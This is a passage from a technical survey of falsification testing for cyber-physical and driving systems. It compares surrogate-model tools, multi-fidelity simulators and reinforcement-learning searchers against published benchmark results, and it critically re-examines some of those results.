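Each d(k) is 0 or 1, exactly one of them is 1, and M is a very large number. Where d(k) is 0, the large M makes the constraint irrelevant. The solver chooses both the throttle pattern and the moment at which the speed is highest. Fast commercial solvers exist for this type of problem, a mixed-integer linear program. In the toy model, the solution is full throttle, with a robustness of −4.8. FReaK would simulate that input on the real model and either return it or refit the surrogate.

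### Why the form of the model matters

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers* (Arjomandbigdeli et al.) compares tools on 21 requirements under the competition's free rule. FReaK was the best 2025 competition tool on 20 of them and succeeded in all ten runs on each, though a language model has since needed fewer simulations on about half of those 20. On the remaining requirement, CC5, the best competition tool was ARIsTEO, with a mean of 31.4 simulations, but random testing needed only 28.5.

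The next table gives the mean numbers of simulations from the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues, with the number of successful runs in brackets where fewer than ten runs succeeded.

| Requirement | Random, free rule | ARIsTEO, free rule | FReaK, free rule | Random, fixed rule | ARIsTEO, fixed rule | FReaK, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | – (0) | – (0) | 4.8 | – (0) | – (0) | 4.5 |
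| AT6b | 251.3 | 397.0 (5) | 6.2 | 472.2 | 504.5 (6) | 17.4 |
| NN | 38.6 | 49.8 (4) | 2.0 | 277.2 | 96.0 | 37.2 |
| AT51 | 923.0 (1) | – (0) | 8.7 | 20.5 | 6.9 | 17.7 |
| AT54 | 932.0 (3) | 577.2 (8) | 2.4 | 47.9 | 34.3 | 103.0 |
| CC4 | – (0) | – (0) | 176.7 | – (0) | – (0) | 1,349.9 |

On AT6b under the free rule, ARIsTEO used about 1,900 simulations per counterexample, counting its five failed runs, while random testing used 251.

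One likely reason is that a linear model of the original signals, such as the ARX model, can't represent gear changes. It has one set of coefficients for all gears, so it has to average over them. Gear changes matter for AT6b because shifting up lowers the engine speed while the car keeps accelerating. A model that uses transformed variables can follow the resulting engine speed curve more closely.

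AT1 shows that the way a tool searches its model also matters. The toy model above predicts a top speed of 124.8, while the real simulator gives 120.2. This error is harmless if the tool searches for the worst input, because the model's worst input is still full throttle. But a search that stops at the first predicted failure might return a constant throttle of 97, for which the toy model predicts a speed of 121.1. That test would almost certainly pass on the real simulator, where even full throttle barely exceeds the limit. ARIsTEO stops at the first predicted failure, so on AT1 its model must be accurate to within about 0.2% before its predictions are reliable.

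Small errors also add up when a model takes many short steps. If y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u and the input u stays constant, the output settles at b·u/(1 − a). Lowering a from 0.999 to 0.9985, a change of 0.05%, lowers that final value by a third. FReaK takes far fewer steps, usually one per control point, so a 100-second run with ten control points needs only ten.

A less flexible model can work better than a more flexible one. Menghi and colleagues compared 35 configurations of ARIsTEO, covering five linear and two nonlinear types of model, by how often and how quickly they led to failures. The two best were both linear. One found failures in 46% of runs and the other in 52%, but the first needed fewer rounds. All the others, including every ARX version, were worse on both measures. ARIsTEO used an ARX model in the competition, so its results there may understate what the loop can do.

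Some of FReaK's advantage under the free rule probably came from the shape of its signals. On AT54, at least five of its ten runs found a failure on the first simulation. FReaK has no surrogate until it has run a random simulation, so either its random signals were much more likely to cause a failure than those of ordinary random testing, or the published counts leave out the initial run. Under the fixed rule, where every tool uses the same form of signal, FReaK needed about twice as many simulations on AT54 as random testing. AT1 and AT6b are better evidence that the surrogate helps, because FReaK kept its lead there under the fixed rule.

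### Neural and symbolic models

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) argues that Koopman models are inexact for most nonlinear systems and work poorly for those that can settle into any of several states or cycle indefinitely. The paper's tool, FalConN, instead fits a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a small neural network gives the rate of change of each variable. Engineers can build known physics into the equation and let the network learn only the rest.

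Optimising directly through the network is slow, so FalConN adds a step called symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that behaves like the network. A solver then looks for the input that minimises the robustness of the formula's trajectory. It needs smooth functions, so the program replaces each minimum in the robustness with the approximation

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)),

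which becomes exact as k grows. With k = 2, the value FalConN uses, the approximate minimum of 1 and 2 is 0.94. As in the other loops, a run on the real simulator confirms or rejects the result.

Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the levitating magnet with a budget of ten simulations per run. It found a violation in all ten runs for both the standard requirement and a version with a wider tolerance, using an average of 3.0 and 2.4 simulations respectively. For a third requirement, about how the magnet settles in the first three seconds, it found a violation in six runs, with an average of 4.8 simulations. FReaK found a violation of that requirement in all ten runs, but needed an average of 192.3 simulations under the free rule.

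These counts are not directly comparable with the competition's. The standard requirement gives the magnet about two seconds to settle after it strays from its target, and the competition requires jumps in the target to be at least three seconds apart. FalConN chose its inputs freely within their allowed range, and its counterexamples kept moving the target before the magnet could settle, which makes the requirement much easier to violate. FalConN also hasn't been tried on systems with switches such as gear changes, which Kötz and colleagues leave for future work.

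### Decision trees and automata

FlexiFal's competition entry used a score surrogate, a decision tree that divides the input space with yes/no questions, such as whether the throttle at ten seconds is above 60. Each leaf, or final branch, predicts one robustness value. The program finds a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero, and runs new tests that satisfy the conditions leading to it. If they all pass, it adds data and builds a new tree. An engineer can read the conditions for the chosen leaf as a description of when the system fails.

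The tree needs training data even when failures are common. On AT53, the requirement for third gear, FlexiFal used a median of 75 simulations under the fixed rule, while random testing used a median of one. On the harder AT6b, FlexiFal did better, with a mean of 265 simulations against 472 for random testing.

FalCAuN learns an automaton, a model with a finite number of states that moves between them according to the input. For the transmission car, FalCAuN can change the throttle and brake every two seconds, choosing from a few settings. A model checker then searches all possible paths through the automaton for one that violates the requirement, and FalCAuN tests that path on the real system. It can use the same automaton to check several requirements.

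The coarse inputs helped on AT1, as described earlier, but FalCAuN never found a violation of AT6b, perhaps because the only throttle setting between zero and full was 50. FalCAuN also samples the system's behaviour at coarse time steps. On CC4, it reported failures in five runs that the competition's reference program did not confirm. Khandait and colleagues attribute such mismatches to behaviour between the sampled points, which FalCAuN can miss.

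### Skipping simulations in driving tests

Surrogates for driving software usually predict scores, because the full state of a traffic scene is hard to model. In surrogate-assisted evolutionary search, a genetic algorithm creates new scenarios as usual, and the surrogate decides which of them to simulate. (A simplified second simulator can also provide the cheap predictions.)

A cautious rule is to skip a simulation only if the whole prediction interval lies on one side of the pass/fail line. With robustness, the line is at zero:

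| Predicted robustness | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 5 | skip, and use the predicted score |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | simulate |
| −3 | −5 to −1 | treat as a likely failure, and simulate before reporting it |

If the rule lets the program skip 12 of the 20 scenarios in each generation, a budget of 360 simulations covers 45 generations instead of 18.

When failures are rare, the rule could skip all of them even if its intervals are accurate. About 2.5% of true scores fall below accurate intervals, so up to 25 of every 1,000 skipped tests could be failures. Random tests of AT6b fail only about four times in 1,000.

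Another approach is to fit several different surrogates and simulate a test only when their predictions disagree. Nejati and colleagues found that four of the 14 papers used this approach and three filtered tests with a single surrogate.

In 2022, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, used such disagreement to choose what to learn next. Their tool, SAMOTA, tested Pylot, an open-source driving system built from neural networks, against six safety requirements in CARLA. It alternates between two searches:

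- The global search fits three types of surrogate to all past tests. For each requirement not yet violated, it simulates the test with the worst predicted outcome and the test on which the surrogates disagree most.
- The local search takes the most dangerous 20% of past tests, groups them into clusters and fits a separate surrogate to each cluster. It then simulates the most promising test from each.

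Each scenario took five to ten minutes to simulate, and each search had two hours. Two evolutionary algorithms without surrogates completed about five generations in that time and did not do significantly better than random testing. SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations, nearly all of them on the surrogates, and found violations of significantly more requirements. A randomly chosen SAMOTA run found more violated requirements than a randomly chosen run of random testing about 81% of the time, counting ties as half.

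SAMOTA needed time to collect data, however. It trailed one of the evolutionary algorithms after 20 minutes, and its lead was clear only after 80. The study covers one driving system, and Ul Haq and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink in much longer runs.

### Repeating earlier studies

Nejati and colleagues repeated two earlier studies of surrogates, including one on NSGAII-DT, which combines NSGA-II with decision trees. NSGAII-DT uses the tree to identify regions of the input space where failures are common, not to replace simulations. It runs NSGA-II inside those regions, then builds a new tree from all the results.

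The original study tested emergency braking and the repeat tested automated valet parking, both in PreScan. The version with trees found more distinct failures both times, 731 against 411 in the original and 1,733 against 639 in the repeat. But both counts rely on the loose definition of distinct failures described earlier, which favours a search that concentrates on dangerous regions. The original study also reported that the trees spread the best solutions more evenly, but the repeat did not confirm this. On a measure of the overall quality of the best solutions, the version with trees led early, but the lead had disappeared by the end of the five-hour search.

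The other repeat followed ARIsTEO through three years of the competition, with the same surrogate settings each year. Most results were consistent. AT1 was never violated in any year. The largest changes came from set-up errors, beyond the CC4 mistake described earlier:

| Requirement | Early result | Error | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFC33, fixed rule | 50 of 50 runs in 2020 and 2021 | wrong input range, then control points in the wrong order | 0 of 10 |
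| NNx, fixed rule | 50 of 50 runs in 2021 | input range of another requirement | 0 of 10 |
| NN, free rule | 50 of 50 runs in 2020 and 2021 | requirement checked up to 18 s instead of 37 s | 1 of 10 |

The error given for NN can't explain its result. A run that breaks the requirement within 18 seconds also breaks it within 37, so correcting the window should have made failures easier to find. ARIsTEO still succeeded in all ten runs under the fixed rule in 2022, which suggests that the NN result came from a change in the shape of the free-rule signals.

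### How surrogates fail, and how to check

A surrogate may have few failures to learn from. If one test in 251 fails, as for AT6b, there is a two-thirds chance that 100 random training tests contain no failures. A model that always predicts a pass would be 99.6% accurate but would find no failures, so overall accuracy is the wrong measure. If some failures are known, the engineer can leave some of them out of the training data and count how many the surrogate would have skipped. If none are known, the engineer can simulate a random sample of the skipped tests. If 300 of these are simulated and all pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of skipped tests are failures.

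Surrogates can also make confident but wrong predictions far from their data. Kötz and colleagues note that missing data near the failures can lead to spurious counterexamples. A search makes this more likely because it looks for the lowest predictions, and so tends to find places where the predictions are too low. The loops in ARIsTEO and FReaK correct such errors by simulating every predicted failure. It is harder to notice when a surrogate wrongly predicts that a region is safe, because the search then avoids that region and collects no data there to correct the mistake. Agreement between several surrogates is also limited evidence that they are right, since they were all trained on the same tests.

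A useful check on a surrogate is to record its prediction before running each simulation. About 19 of 20 new results should fall inside their predicted 95% intervals. The tests should include some that the search picked, because a surrogate can predict well on random inputs and badly on the ones that matter. Using perhaps one simulation in ten for a random test can also reveal failures in regions where the surrogate predicts none.

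Published counts can omit simulations used for setup. The FlexiFal team used trial and error to find the smallest training set that still led to a failure, and the published mean counts don't show how many simulations that took. One version of SAMOTA started with a database of past tests, built in the same way as a set of 587 scenarios used elsewhere in the study. Simulating 587 scenarios at five to ten minutes each takes 49 to 98 hours, none of which counted towards the two-hour budget. This version was faster in the first hour, but by the end it was not significantly better than the version that started with no data.

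To check for this, an engineer can count all the simulations run before the search, including those used to tune the surrogate, and divide by the number of campaigns that will use it. A two-hour campaign has time for at most 24 of these scenarios. Even if the database made all of them unnecessary, it would take 25 campaigns to save as many simulations as were run to build it. If the scenarios were already run in earlier testing, building the database requires no extra simulations, but after a software update the engineer should rerun a few to see whether the old scores still hold.

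## Combining a cheap simulator with an expensive one

Many teams already have a second, faster simulator of the same system, so they can get results quickly without training a surrogate. A high-fidelity simulator is detailed and slow. For driving software, it may generate realistic sensor data and compute the car's physics in detail. A low-fidelity simulator of the same scenario leaves much of this out. The one that Sorokin and colleagues used for emergency braking gives the driving software the pedestrian's exact position and models the car with one front wheel and one rear wheel. It ran 663 tests in three hours on average, while the high-fidelity simulator CARLA ran 360.

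The extra tests are only useful if their results carry over to the high-fidelity simulator, and a low-fidelity simulator can be wrong in two ways. A false failure is a test that fails in the low-fidelity simulator but passes in the high-fidelity one. Testers can reject it with one high-fidelity run, but false failures can also draw the search towards harmless scenarios. A missed failure is a test that passes in the low-fidelity simulator but would fail in the high-fidelity one. Missed failures are worse because testers rarely rerun a test that passed, and the search tends to move away from it.

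Low-fidelity tests alone did badly in this study. After the team reran the reported failures in CARLA, the 663 low-fidelity tests yielded 17 real failures per search, compared with 76 from the 360 CARLA tests. In a cut-in scenario, where a slower car moves into the lane of the car under test, six low-fidelity searches found no real failures.

### Predicting when two simulators agree

SimFusion, the tool that Sorokin and colleagues built, chooses a simulator for each test:

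1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators, and label each one according to whether the two verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier that takes a scenario's numbers and returns the probability of agreement.
3. Set a threshold for that probability. The team used 0.8.
4. Generate new scenarios with NSGA-II. Run each one in the low-fidelity simulator if its probability is above the threshold, and in the high-fidelity simulator otherwise.
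5. Use the resulting scores, from whichever simulator produced them, to select the next generation.
6. After the search, rerun the low-fidelity failures in the high-fidelity simulator.

A higher threshold sends more tests to the high-fidelity simulator, which takes longer but should reduce missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues argue that agreement is easier to learn than the driving software's behavior, which a surrogate has to predict.

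They ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The verdicts agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Such rates can be misleading when most tests pass. If each of two simulators fails 10% of tests, but never the same ones, they still agree on 80%. The paper's precision and recall figures give a more detailed picture:

| Result | Where 78.5% agree | Where 62.3% agree |
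|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 76.8% | 60.5% |
| Both fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| False failure | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Missed failure | 5.0% | 13.4% |

More than 90% of the failures found in the low-fidelity simulators were false, and those simulators missed at least three-quarters of the real ones. The paper calls missed failures the more common error, but these figures contradict that. The two driving systems also appear to be swapped in the paper's list of precision and recall, so the columns here give only the agreement rates.

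The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, are less impressive than they look. They were 0.87 for braking, 0.86 for cut-in and 0.75 for the motorway. At the stated agreement rates, a rule that always predicts agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX.

### SimFusion's results

The team tested Autoware Mini in the braking and cut-in scenarios, with CARLA as the high-fidelity simulator. They tested FrenetiX in a motorway lane change, with BeamNG.tech as the high-fidelity simulator. They ran six searches per scenario with each method. Searches lasted 3 hours for braking, 2.5 hours for cut-in and 6 hours for the motorway. The surrogate-assisted search used the skipping rule described earlier. The table gives the mean number of confirmed failures per search and, in brackets, the mean number of scenarios evaluated.

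| Scenario | SimFusion | Surrogate-assisted | High-fidelity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 247 (410) | 164 (310) | 76 (360) |
| Cut-in | 177 (305) | 88 (825) | 129 (320) |
| Motorway | 44 (118) | 37 (267) | 16 (70) |

In the cut-in scenario, the search found about a third fewer failures with the surrogate than without it, even though the surrogate let the search evaluate more than twice as many scenarios.

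Sorokin and colleagues report that SimFusion's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant in all three scenarios. Their counts for individual runs clearly support this only for braking, where SimFusion found more failures than the surrogate-assisted search in 33 of the 36 possible pairings of runs. In the cut-in scenario, it beat the high-fidelity search in 30 of 36 pairings, which gives a p-value of about 0.065 in a two-sided rank-sum test. On the motorway, it beat the surrogate-assisted search in only 20 of 36 pairings, counting ties as half, and two of the six surrogate-assisted runs found more failures than any SimFusion run. The evidence that SimFusion beats high-fidelity search on the motorway is much stronger, since it found more failures in all 36 pairings.

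SimFusion also found more kinds of failure than the high-fidelity search. It covered 94% of the failure clusters versus 60% in braking, 100% versus 83% in cut-in, and 88% versus 77% on the motorway. In braking, however, the failures it found were less evenly spread across the clusters, so many were variations on the same few crashes.

### How much the classifier contributes

SimFusion's search must have spent more of its time in regions where failures are common, because faster testing explains little of the gain. In the braking scenario, SimFusion ran 14% more tests than the high-fidelity search but found more than three times as many failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests and found 38% more failures.

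To find out whether the classifier was responsible for the gain, the team replaced it with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than this random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. On the motorway, that implies about 36 failures per search with random routing, compared with 44 for SimFusion and 16 for the high-fidelity search. Random routing therefore achieves about 70% of SimFusion's gain over the high-fidelity search, and the share is similar for Autoware Mini. Much of the benefit seems to come from mixing the simulators, even at random. One possible reason is that low-fidelity scores change more smoothly from one scenario to the next, which could guide the search even when the verdicts are wrong, but the study didn't test this.

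The team also reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator. Of these, 20% of the braking tests failed in CARLA and 16% of the motorway tests failed in BeamNG.tech. In the original paired runs, the corresponding shares were 18% for one driving system and 6% for the other. A low-fidelity pass was therefore no more reliable when the classifier had predicted that the simulators would agree, perhaps partly because the search had moved into more dangerous regions, where the simulators disagree more often.

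A braking search ran about 168 low-fidelity tests. If a fifth of them missed a failure, the search would have missed 34 failures, far fewer than the 247 it found. An engineer collecting examples of failures can accept these misses, but the passing tests are poor evidence that a region is safe.

Sharing the 7.4 hours of paired training runs among six searches raises the classifier's time per failure in braking from 44 to 62 seconds. Random routing needs no training runs and takes about 51 seconds per failure, if the 17% figure holds for braking. On these numbers, the training runs would have to be shared among about 15 braking searches for the classifier to match random routing.

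These times exclude the final reruns of low-fidelity failures. The reruns could add as much as 1.4 hours to a braking search if every low-fidelity test had failed.

### Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation

SimFusion uses a low-fidelity result in place of a high-fidelity one, whereas multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation uses it to help predict the high-fidelity result. At each step, the optimiser chooses both a test and a simulator by weighing the expected information against the computation required.

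Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, connect the simulators with a linear equation:

high-fidelity score = η × low-fidelity score + gap.

The number η scales one score to the other, and a separate Gaussian process models how the gap varies between tests. The program then picks the test and simulator with the highest value of

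expected information about the location of the lowest score / cost of the run.

As a simplified example, suppose η is 1, the low-fidelity scores have a variance of 4 and the gap has a variance of 1. The high-fidelity scores then have a variance of 5, and one low-fidelity run removes 4/5 of the uncertainty about that test's high-fidelity score. If a low-fidelity run uses a tenth as much compute as a high-fidelity run, it removes eight times as much uncertainty per unit of compute. If it instead uses half as much compute and removes only 49% of the uncertainty, the two simulators are about equally efficient. The low-fidelity simulator would then be a poor choice, because the program also has to spend runs learning η and the gap.

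Shahrooei and colleagues tested the method on five small control problems and compared it with Bayesian optimisation that used only the high-fidelity simulator. The ranges below cover versions of the method with two and three simulators.

| Problem | Cost of high-fidelity run relative to low-fidelity run | Reduction in cost per counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 20.8 | 32% to 50% |
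| Landing on the moon | 4.5 | 65% to 69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 18% to 26% |
| Merging traffic | 2.6 | 3% to 58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 61% to 70% |

A low-fidelity simulator that used less compute didn't always save more. The lunar lander's low-fidelity simulator used only modestly less compute than the high-fidelity one, but its results were close, and it saved about as much as the roundabout simulator, which used far less. These compute figures are not pure running times, because the team multiplied each time ratio by a measure of how similar the two simulators' trajectories were. In four of the five problems, the method also found fewer counterexamples than high-fidelity search over the same number of steps, so its advantage depends on the low-fidelity steps using little compute.

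### Lower settings on the same simulator

Sometimes the second simulator is the first one run at lower fidelity. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues vary the frame rate of the driving simulator MetaDrive from 10 to 60 frames per second. A run at 10 frames per second takes a sixth as much computation as one at 60. In 92.5% of 1,000 random scenarios, the driving score, measured from 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.05 from one frame rate to the next.

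Their tool, MFBO-Drive, picks the scenario predicted to be most promising at 60 frames per second, then runs it at the lowest frame rate predicted to give nearly the same score. In early trials, the search relied too much on low frame rates and could settle on misleading scenarios, so the team added a rule that forces a run at 60 frames per second with a probability of 10%.

The team repeated each search 50 times, giving each repeat a budget equivalent to 100 full-rate runs, and measured how far the best scenario it found was from the worst one in a set of 100,000. Averaged over the whole budget, this distance was 16.8% smaller for MFBO-Drive than for single-fidelity Bayesian optimisation. MFBO-Drive was ahead in 68% of pairings after a sixth of the budget, but there was no significant difference by the end. It therefore mainly helps campaigns that have to stop early.

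A tester can also reduce computation by simulating each scenario fewer times. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, did this at the driverless-car company Waymo, using 44,911 recorded stretches of driving. A full evaluation simulates each stretch 32 times, with other road users behaving differently each time, and takes a low percentile of the time to collision. The reduced evaluation uses five of the 32 simulations.

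Each search had a budget worth 50 full evaluations to train its model. The model then guided the selection of about 2,250 stretches for full evaluation, and the team counted what share of all failures they contained:

| How the search chose its training tests | Full evaluations only | Full and cheap evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.8% | 46.0% |
| With an acquisition function | 38.8% | 51.1% |

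Adding evaluations that used five simulations instead of 32 helped more than choosing the tests carefully, much as random routing provided most of SimFusion's gain. The conditions were favourable, though, because the five-simulation scores, while noisier, came from the same simulator with the same physics.

### How good the cheap source has to be

The most explicit guidance comes from chemistry, where researchers also choose between rough calculations and expensive measurements. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) recommends a cheap source that costs less than about a tenth as much as the expensive one and predicts its results with an R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction.

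In one task from a study of this approach, a cheap calculation with an R² of 0.99 against the expensive source cost a sixth as much and reduced the cost of the search by up to 56%. When the researchers raised the calculation's cost to half that of the expensive source and lowered its R² to 0.49, one of the two versions of the search saved only 7%, and the other did worse than using the expensive source alone. *Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (2024) likewise found that the correlation had to be surprisingly high, and the cost surprisingly low, before the cheap source gave any advantage.

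An irrelevant source can set a search back permanently. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) gave a search a low-fidelity source unrelated to the problem. The search kept using it and never caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

One safeguard is to run an ordinary search alongside the multi-fidelity one. The program runs the multi-fidelity search's proposed test only if the joint model can already predict the result of the ordinary search's next test with little uncertainty and the proposed test offers enough information for the resources it uses. Otherwise, it runs the ordinary search's test on the expensive simulator.

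*Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (2022) instead uses the initial data to decide whether to include a low-fidelity source at all. Because the decision is based on the overall correlation, the method could reject a simulator that is accurate in only part of the search space, even if that part contains the failures.

SimFusion's low-fidelity simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the high-fidelity ones, far short of what the chemistry rule requires, but they still helped. The rule applies to searches that fit one model to the scores of both sources. SimFusion doesn't do this, so testers can't use the rule to reject mixing simulators in an evolutionary search.

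### Reducing a simulator to one requirement

A team without a second simulator can make one by removing everything that a particular requirement doesn't depend on. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, did this for a drone with an emergency parachute. The requirement is that the parachute opens within a set time whenever the drone is in the air with a low battery. A bug in the controller blocks the parachute when the drone is outside an altitude range meant for normal use.

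The full simulation took 24.7 seconds. Sayom and Garcia built a reduced model that kept two of the controller's modes, flying to a waypoint and deploying the parachute, and two physical variables, battery level and altitude. It ran in under half a second. The reduced model violated the requirement 80 times in 200 runs, and had no violations in another 200 after they fixed the bug.

A simplified model like this can miss any failure that depends on the parts it leaves out. The drone model doesn't include take-off or landing, so it can't reveal a parachute that stays shut during those phases. It also can't show strong wind draining the battery early. Finding zero violations after the fix therefore shows only that the simplified controller no longer has this bug.

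The evidence that the reduction preserves failures is also thin. Sayom and Garcia already knew about the bug and left out the modes that it didn't involve. They compared the reduced model with the full simulation on a matching failure, but a few matches can't show that the two agree everywhere. The method also requires access to the controller's code, so it can't be used on a true black box.

Even the time saved depends on whether the goal is to complete all 200 runs or to find one failure. The 200 runs would have taken 82 minutes on the full simulator, compared with less than two on the reduced model. But if 40% of full simulations also fail, finding the first failure takes 2.5 runs on average, or about a minute. Building a reduced model makes little sense for a bug that common, unless the team will rerun the tests after every software change.

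### When a second simulator repays its set-up

Let S be the set-up time, H the time per failure with the high-fidelity simulator alone, and M the time per failure with both simulators, including reruns to confirm failures. The second simulator pays for itself once the number of failures found exceeds

S / (H − M).

If M is not smaller than H, the method never breaks even. For SimFusion in the braking scenario, where H is 142 seconds and M is 44 before the final reruns, the break-even point is about 270 failures, slightly more than one search finds. In the cut-in scenario, H is 70 seconds and M is 51, so with the same set-up time it would take about 1,400 failures, or eight searches, to break even.

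An engineer who needs only one failure is usually better off using only the high-fidelity simulator. For braking, every three-hour search in that simulator found at least 32 failures, so the first would have turned up long before the paired runs were finished. S should also include engineers' time, because maps, timing and vehicle models differ between simulators, and someone has to check that the same parameter values produce the same scenario in both.

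Before setting all this up, a team can rerun its pilot tests in the low-fidelity simulator, starting with the failures and near misses, and measure the share of high-fidelity failures that also fail there. If 30 independently sampled failures all do, then by the rule of three the share of missed failures is below 10% with 95% confidence. If the low-fidelity simulator misses many of them, a pass there isn't enough reason to skip the high-fidelity test, but its scores may still help guide the search. The team can check this with a short trial of random routing before spending hours training a classifier.

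## Reinforcement learning as the searcher

The methods described so far choose a whole test before its simulation starts. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent makes decisions while the simulation is running. It observes the scene, changes something in it (such as another car's throttle or a pedestrian's position), and receives a reward that should grow as the system under test gets closer to failing. Over many simulations, the agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next change in any scene.

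### Testing as a sequence of decisions

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out an early version of the loop:

1. The agent observes the current state, for example the speeds and positions of the vehicles.
2. It chooses an action, which sets the next piece of the input signal.
3. The simulator runs for a fixed time step.
4. The program computes a reward from the specification, and the agent uses it to improve its policy.
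5. When the simulation ends, the program checks the whole run. If it violates the specification, the list of actions is a counterexample. Otherwise, a new simulation begins.

One complete simulation is called an episode. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The value estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state. After each step, the program updates the value:

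Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The learning rate α controls the size of the update, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose braking has a value of 0, gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 10. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value of braking rises to 0.95. Most of that increase comes from the later reward, so the agent can learn to set up a crash several steps ahead.

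Reinforcement learning suits scenarios in which road users react to one another. If a fixed script makes the car in front brake after eight seconds, the test is harmless whenever the car under test has already dropped back. A learned policy can wait until the gap is small before braking. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, also point out that an evolutionary search gets its score only after the simulation has finished, so it can't use what happens during the run. The number of possible scripts also grows quickly with the number of decisions, reaching about two trillion for ten decisions with 17 possible actions each.

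The drawback is that the agent has to learn its policy from simulations, and it starts by choosing at random. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a car with two other cars driving around it. They trained each agent for 1,200 episodes and then froze it for 100 test episodes. At 30 seconds per episode, that would be ten hours of training for 50 minutes of testing.

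### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, an early form of this approach, looks for the most likely failure. Lee and others first used it in 2015 on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and later work applied it to cars at pedestrian crossings. It needs a model of how probable each disturbance x is in state s. Written as a reward, the scoring rule that Corso and colleagues give is:

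- 0 when the system reaches a failure
- −λ when the simulation ends without a failure
- log p(x | s) at every other step.

The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable one. For example, a pedestrian might cause a crash through three slightly unusual movements, each with a probability of 0.1, for a total of −6.9. Another crash might need one movement with a probability of 0.0001 and two with a probability of 0.9, for a total of −9.4. The agent should learn to produce the first crash because its total is higher.

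The penalty λ has to be large. With λ = 5, three ordinary movements that cause no crash would score −5.3, and the best policy would be to avoid crashes. The rule also doesn't measure how close a run came to failing, so for collisions, testers commonly use the smallest distance between the vehicles to guide the search. Either Monte Carlo tree search or a trained policy can choose the disturbances.

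### MORLOT and its replication

MORLOT (Ul Haq et al., 2023) combines Q-learning with a search over several requirements. Ul Haq and colleagues used it to test TransFuser, a neural driving system, in CARLA on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. The Q-learning agent could change the throttle and steering of the car in front, a pedestrian's movement, the weather and the light. The six requirements were to keep to the lane, to avoid hitting vehicles, pedestrians or fixed objects, to arrive on time, and to obey traffic rules.

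MORLOT keeps a separate Q-table for each requirement. At each step, it selects the requirement whose latest reward is highest among those not yet violated, and takes an action from that requirement's table. The 2023 study reported that MORLOT was significantly more effective and efficient than random search and two evolutionary methods, with a large effect size.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with random search. They ran each method 20 times on each route, twice as often as the original study, with four hours per run. They found a switch in the published code that changed how the program detected violations and was documented only later.

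With the switch on, which was the default, the program used the distances between objects and recorded a collision only when a distance reached zero. With it off, the program used the simulator's own collision and lane sensors, which often report a collision while the computed distance is still slightly above zero. MORLOT ran with the switch on, but its code set the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor reported a violation. These collisions therefore counted for MORLOT but not for random search with the switch on.

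The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

Using distances alone, random search never registered a collision with the car in front on any route. With the sensors, it registered an average of 9.2 per run on the left turn. The results for MORLOT and for random search without sensors matched those in the original paper, which suggests that the original comparison used different detectors for the two methods.

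When both used sensor detection, MORLOT and random search did not differ significantly in how many violated requirements they found or how quickly they found them. This doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, but their average violation counts also differed by less than 7%.

### Why MORLOT did not learn

A Q-table is useful only if the agent returns to states it has seen before. The 2023 paper describes rounding the state's values to keep the table small, but Giamattei and colleagues found that the code joined 19 continuous values into one string and treated each new string as a new state. The agent hardly ever revisited a state, so the table grew almost in step with the number of actions. Rounding might not have been enough either, because the rounded scheme still allows 102,541 combinations of weather, fog and light, without counting vehicles or pedestrians.

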